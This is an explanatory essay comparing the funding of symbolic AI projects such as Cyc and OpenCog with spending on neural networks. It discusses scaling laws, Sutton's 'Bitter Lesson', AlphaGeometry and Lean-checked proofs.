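OpenAI already had more money than Cycorp before GPT-3. According to its tax filing, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its total expenses. Adjusted for inflation, its total spending that year was about four times Cyc's yearly average, though much of it went to game-playing programs and robots.

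Spending has since grown greatly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Anthropic figures in the next table come from its stock-market filings, as reported by Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). OpenAI's total for 2025 comes from a leaked financial statement discussed in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and its commitment for 2026 comes from Epoch AI.

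| Company | Period | Spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | computing for research and development |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | computing for research and development |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $7.3 billion | all computing and infrastructure |
| Anthropic | January – September 2026 | $18.8 billion | all computing and infrastructure |
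| OpenAI | 2025 | $34 billion | all costs |
| Anthropic | January – September 2026 | $34.5 billion | all operating expenses |
| OpenAI | 2026 | $50 billion | computing, committed |

Anthropic's operating expenses averaged $126 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so it spent the equivalent of Cyc's lifetime total in less than three days. But much of this paid for serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models took at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion spent on computing in the first half of the year. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the equivalent of Cyc's total in about ten days. Anthropic also had about 5,300 employees in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), enough to do Cyc's 2,000 person-years of work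 in four and a half months.

Most of these figures leave out the cost of creating the training data, because most of the people who wrote it were not working for an AI company. Editors had spent some 20,000 person-years on the English Wikipedia alone by 2011, ten times the labour reported for Cyc. AI companies pay for some data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Reuters reported that Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade examples for training models, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. People are therefore still writing down knowledge for machines by hand, as examples instead of logical rules, on a far larger scale than Lenat could afford.

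### The case for blaming money

Goertzel has long argued that OpenCog and similar projects have had only a tiny fraction of the resources that went into neural networks, and he is clearly right about the amounts. All the money SingularityNET raised in its 2017 sale would have paid for Anthropic's training, research and internal computing for about a day and a half in early 2026.

Denain and Wu's results strengthen this argument. If leading laboratories spend most of their research computing power on finding out what works, a project that can afford only a few attempts is at a serious disadvantage. More engineers might also have solved some of OpenCog's problems earlier, such as the slowness of its programming language, MeTTa.

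Neural networks also benefited from hardware that video-game players had paid for. Players bought graphics processors (GPUs) by the million, and these chips turned out to be very good at the multiplications neural networks need. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. GPUs are much less suited to following links through a large store of symbols, because the program keeps jumping to unpredictable places in memory.

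But symbolic AI had the hardware advantage earlier. For decades, ordinary processors ran step-by-step symbolic programs much better than large neural networks. In the 1980s, several companies even sold computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI.

Neural networks' access to text on the web is an even weaker excuse for Cyc, because Cycorp could download the same text. Lenat planned for Cyc to learn from this kind of material. Neural networks benefited more because they could use ordinary text without anyone translating it into logic.

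### What neural networks did with little money

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. They trained it for five to six days on two gaming GPUs that cost about $500 each. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival. If Cyc spent money at a steady rate after 2002, it had spent about $140 million by 2012, not adjusted for inflation.

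The contest relied on expensive work by others. Fei-Fei Li's team had created the photograph collection, ImageNet, by paying tens of thousands of people online to check labels. The team took its categories from WordNet, the electronic dictionary, so a hand-built network of concepts contributed to the best-known early success of deep learning.

Early language models were cheap too. In 2017 researchers at Google trained the first transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, in three and a half days on eight GPUs. OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 2018 for a month on eight GPUs, which would have cost less than $20,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. GPT-1 raised the best score on a common-sense test, in which a program chooses the right ending for a short story, from 77.6 to 86.5 percent. The researchers' salaries must have cost far more than the computing, and both companies had wealthy backers.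 Still, a group with Cyc's budget could have paid for experiments of this size.

Much of the large-scale investment came after such results. Google paid a reported $44 million for the Toronto researchers' new company a few months after the contest. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI five months after the announcement of GPT-2. Customers now also pay for much of the work. Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 almost covered its operating expenses. OpenAI depended more on investors, since its 2025 revenue was $13 billion and its costs were $34 billion.

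Symbolic AI also had years of generous funding. Japan spent more than $400 million on its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and aimed to build computers for logical reasoning. DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing programme, which included a lot of work on expert systems. Cyc had steady funding for decades, which few university groups working on neural networks could count on.

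A lack of money can help explain why OpenCog is unfinished, but it can't explain why neural networks got impressive results before they had large budgets, while Cyc did not learn to read even with an average of $9 million a year.

### What AGI researchers expected from money

AGI researchers themselves once doubted that money was the main obstacle. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees of the AGI-09 conference in 2009, most of them active AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median answer gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. (In a Turing test, a program tries to pass for a person in a written conversation.)

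When the attendees imagined an extra $100 billion in funding, their forecasts changed by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some imagined $1 billion instead. A strong majority thought that designs combining several methods, such as OpenCog's, were more likely to make a critical contribution than narrow technical approaches.

The survey is weak evidence about what funding can achieve, since it recorded the opinions of 21 attendees who were probably unusually optimistic about AGI. It is better evidence about how people in the field saw their own work. If the attendees had thought their projects lacked only money, they would have expected $100 billion to save much more than a few years.

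Events suggest that the attendees surveyed by Baum and his colleagues underestimated the effect of money. Companies have since spent far more than $100 billion on AI. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. That was 15 years before the survey's median date, although Baum and his colleagues had encouraged attendees who asked about the test to imagine one lasting an hour. But most of this money went to language models, which were already known to improve with more computing.

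### What each extra dollar buys

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training text and the computing used. Researchers measure the error from the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and a higher probability means a lower error.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error fell smoothly as they increased any of the three quantities, provided the other two did not hold it back. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this formula, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of pieces of training text:

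```
error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N = 7 billion,    D = 140 billion:    1.69 + 0.183 + 0.311 = 2.184
N = 70 billion,   D = 1.4 trillion:   1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936
N = 700 billion,  D = 14 trillion:    1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814
```

Each line needs 100 times as much computing as the one before, because both the model and the text are ten times larger. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Each hundredfold increase in computing halves the rest of the error. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next piece rises from about 11 to 14 and then 16 percent. (A later analysis found different constants but confirmed the general pattern.)

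The returns diminish quickly, but developers can predict them. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. At the same price per unit of computing, a run of that size would cost about $4,000. An investor could therefore get fairly good evidence about an expensive model before paying for it.

The formula predicts a model's error rather than its ability, and a small improvement in prediction may have a large effect on one task and none on another. The largest budget also doesn't always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not considered markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, although xAI had used more data for its initial training than any other developer. Better methods can also greatly reduce the spending needed. Epoch AI estimates that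 the techniques behind reasoning models, introduced around September 2024, allowed developers to cut initial training about tenfold without losing performance.

No published curve relates the number of assertions in Cyc to its ability. At the average price of $5.71 per assertion, increasing Cyc from 30 million to 300 million assertions would cost about $1.5 billion. Several AI companies could afford that, but they would have no way to estimate how many more questions Cyc would answer. The closest evidence comes from the Halo chemistry examination, where Cyc's much larger knowledge base gave it no measurable advantage.

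If Cycorp had kept old copies of Cyc, it could have cheaply measured how performance changed as Cyc grew, by giving the copies with 1 million, 5 million and 25 million assertions the same 1,000 everyday questions. A steady rise in scores would have been a strong argument for more funding. OpenCog would need to measure how performance changes as developers add mechanisms, which Goertzel's 2026 proposal could do.

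### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that building human knowledge into AI programs had repeatedly helped at first, but that general methods that could use more computing eventually did much better. Massive search won in chess, and in speech recognition statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods with the most potential to use more computing.

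Falling computing prices make this argument especially serious for Cyc. Cottier and colleagues used a trend in which a dollar buys 38 percent more GPU performance each year, or about 25 times as much after ten years. A budget that mostly pays people to write assertions benefits little from this. The resources of two projects with equal, constant budgets would therefore become increasingly unequal if one bought computing and the other bought labour.

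Sutton's critics pointed out how much human design remained. In "A Better Lesson", the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied that people had designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks did not have to learn this. People had also chosen and labelled the training data. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling argued that data mattered as much as computing and that built-in knowledge was valuable where data was scarce.

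A Google team tested something close to this in 2020 by comparing networks designed for images with transformers, which have much less knowledge about images built in. The specialised networks did better after training on about a million pictures, but the transformers did better after training on 300 million. So Welling was right about scarce data, and Sutton was right about plentiful data.

This suggests that hand-written knowledge is still worth its price where examples are scarce. A rare disease or a new machine may have too few examples for a network to learn from, but an expert can still state some rules about it. Everyday common sense is almost the opposite case, because people have written billions of pages of text that depend on it.

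Sutton's argument counts against writing knowledge by hand, but not against symbolic methods in general. OpenCog's MOSES, for example, searches for programs, and it can try more of them on a faster computer. Language models fit his argument imperfectly. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticized them for relying on human text and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually.

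### Proofs that a computer can check

Some of AI's best results in mathematics come from neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from a diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the engine runs again.

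The team tested several versions on the same 30 problems. The symbolic engine alone solved 14. Adding human-written rules of thumb for choosing extra points raised this to 18, and using the trained language model instead raised it to 25. The language model had learned from 100 million examples that the symbolic engine generated. Lenat and Marcus similarly proposed that Cyc generate obvious truths for training language models.

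Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined the symbolic engine with an algebraic method that the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün had developed in the 1970s. The combination used no neural network and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Better symbolic methods had removed more than half of AlphaGeometry's lead for almost no money.

Other systems write proofs for Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Here is a very short one:

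```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that adding two whole numbers in either order gives the same result. The part after it is the proof, which applies a theorem already in Lean's library. If somebody changed the statement to `a + b = b + b`, Lean would reject the proof. A small core program checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

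In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported.

Supporters of hand-built knowledge can reasonably claim some credit for such results. People designed Lean's logic, and volunteers wrote most of its main library, mathlib, which had more than 200,000 theorems by 2025. Like Cyc, mathlib is a huge collection of formal statements that people have organised so that others can build on them. Lean also gives a language model a reliable way to check whether a long argument is correct, which the model lacks on its own. Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to check language models in much the same way.

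But finding a proof is usually the hard part, and the systems learned to do that from data and practice. They may not need a formal checker to find one. DeepMind's system for the 2024 Olympiad used Lean for most of its non-geometry solutions, whereas the systems that reached gold-medal scores in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Lean is still valuable because it saves people from verifying every step, though somebody has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

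Mathematics is also unusually suited to explicit knowledge. A theorem has no exceptions and stays true when somebody adds another theorem to the library, whereas most of Cyc's rules are only true by default, and a new fact can overturn a conclusion. No program can prove that parents usually smile when their child takes a first step, so Cyc's staff had to rely on their own judgement. Lean's success therefore supports Lenat's belief in explicit reasoning much more than his belief that people should write down common sense by hand.
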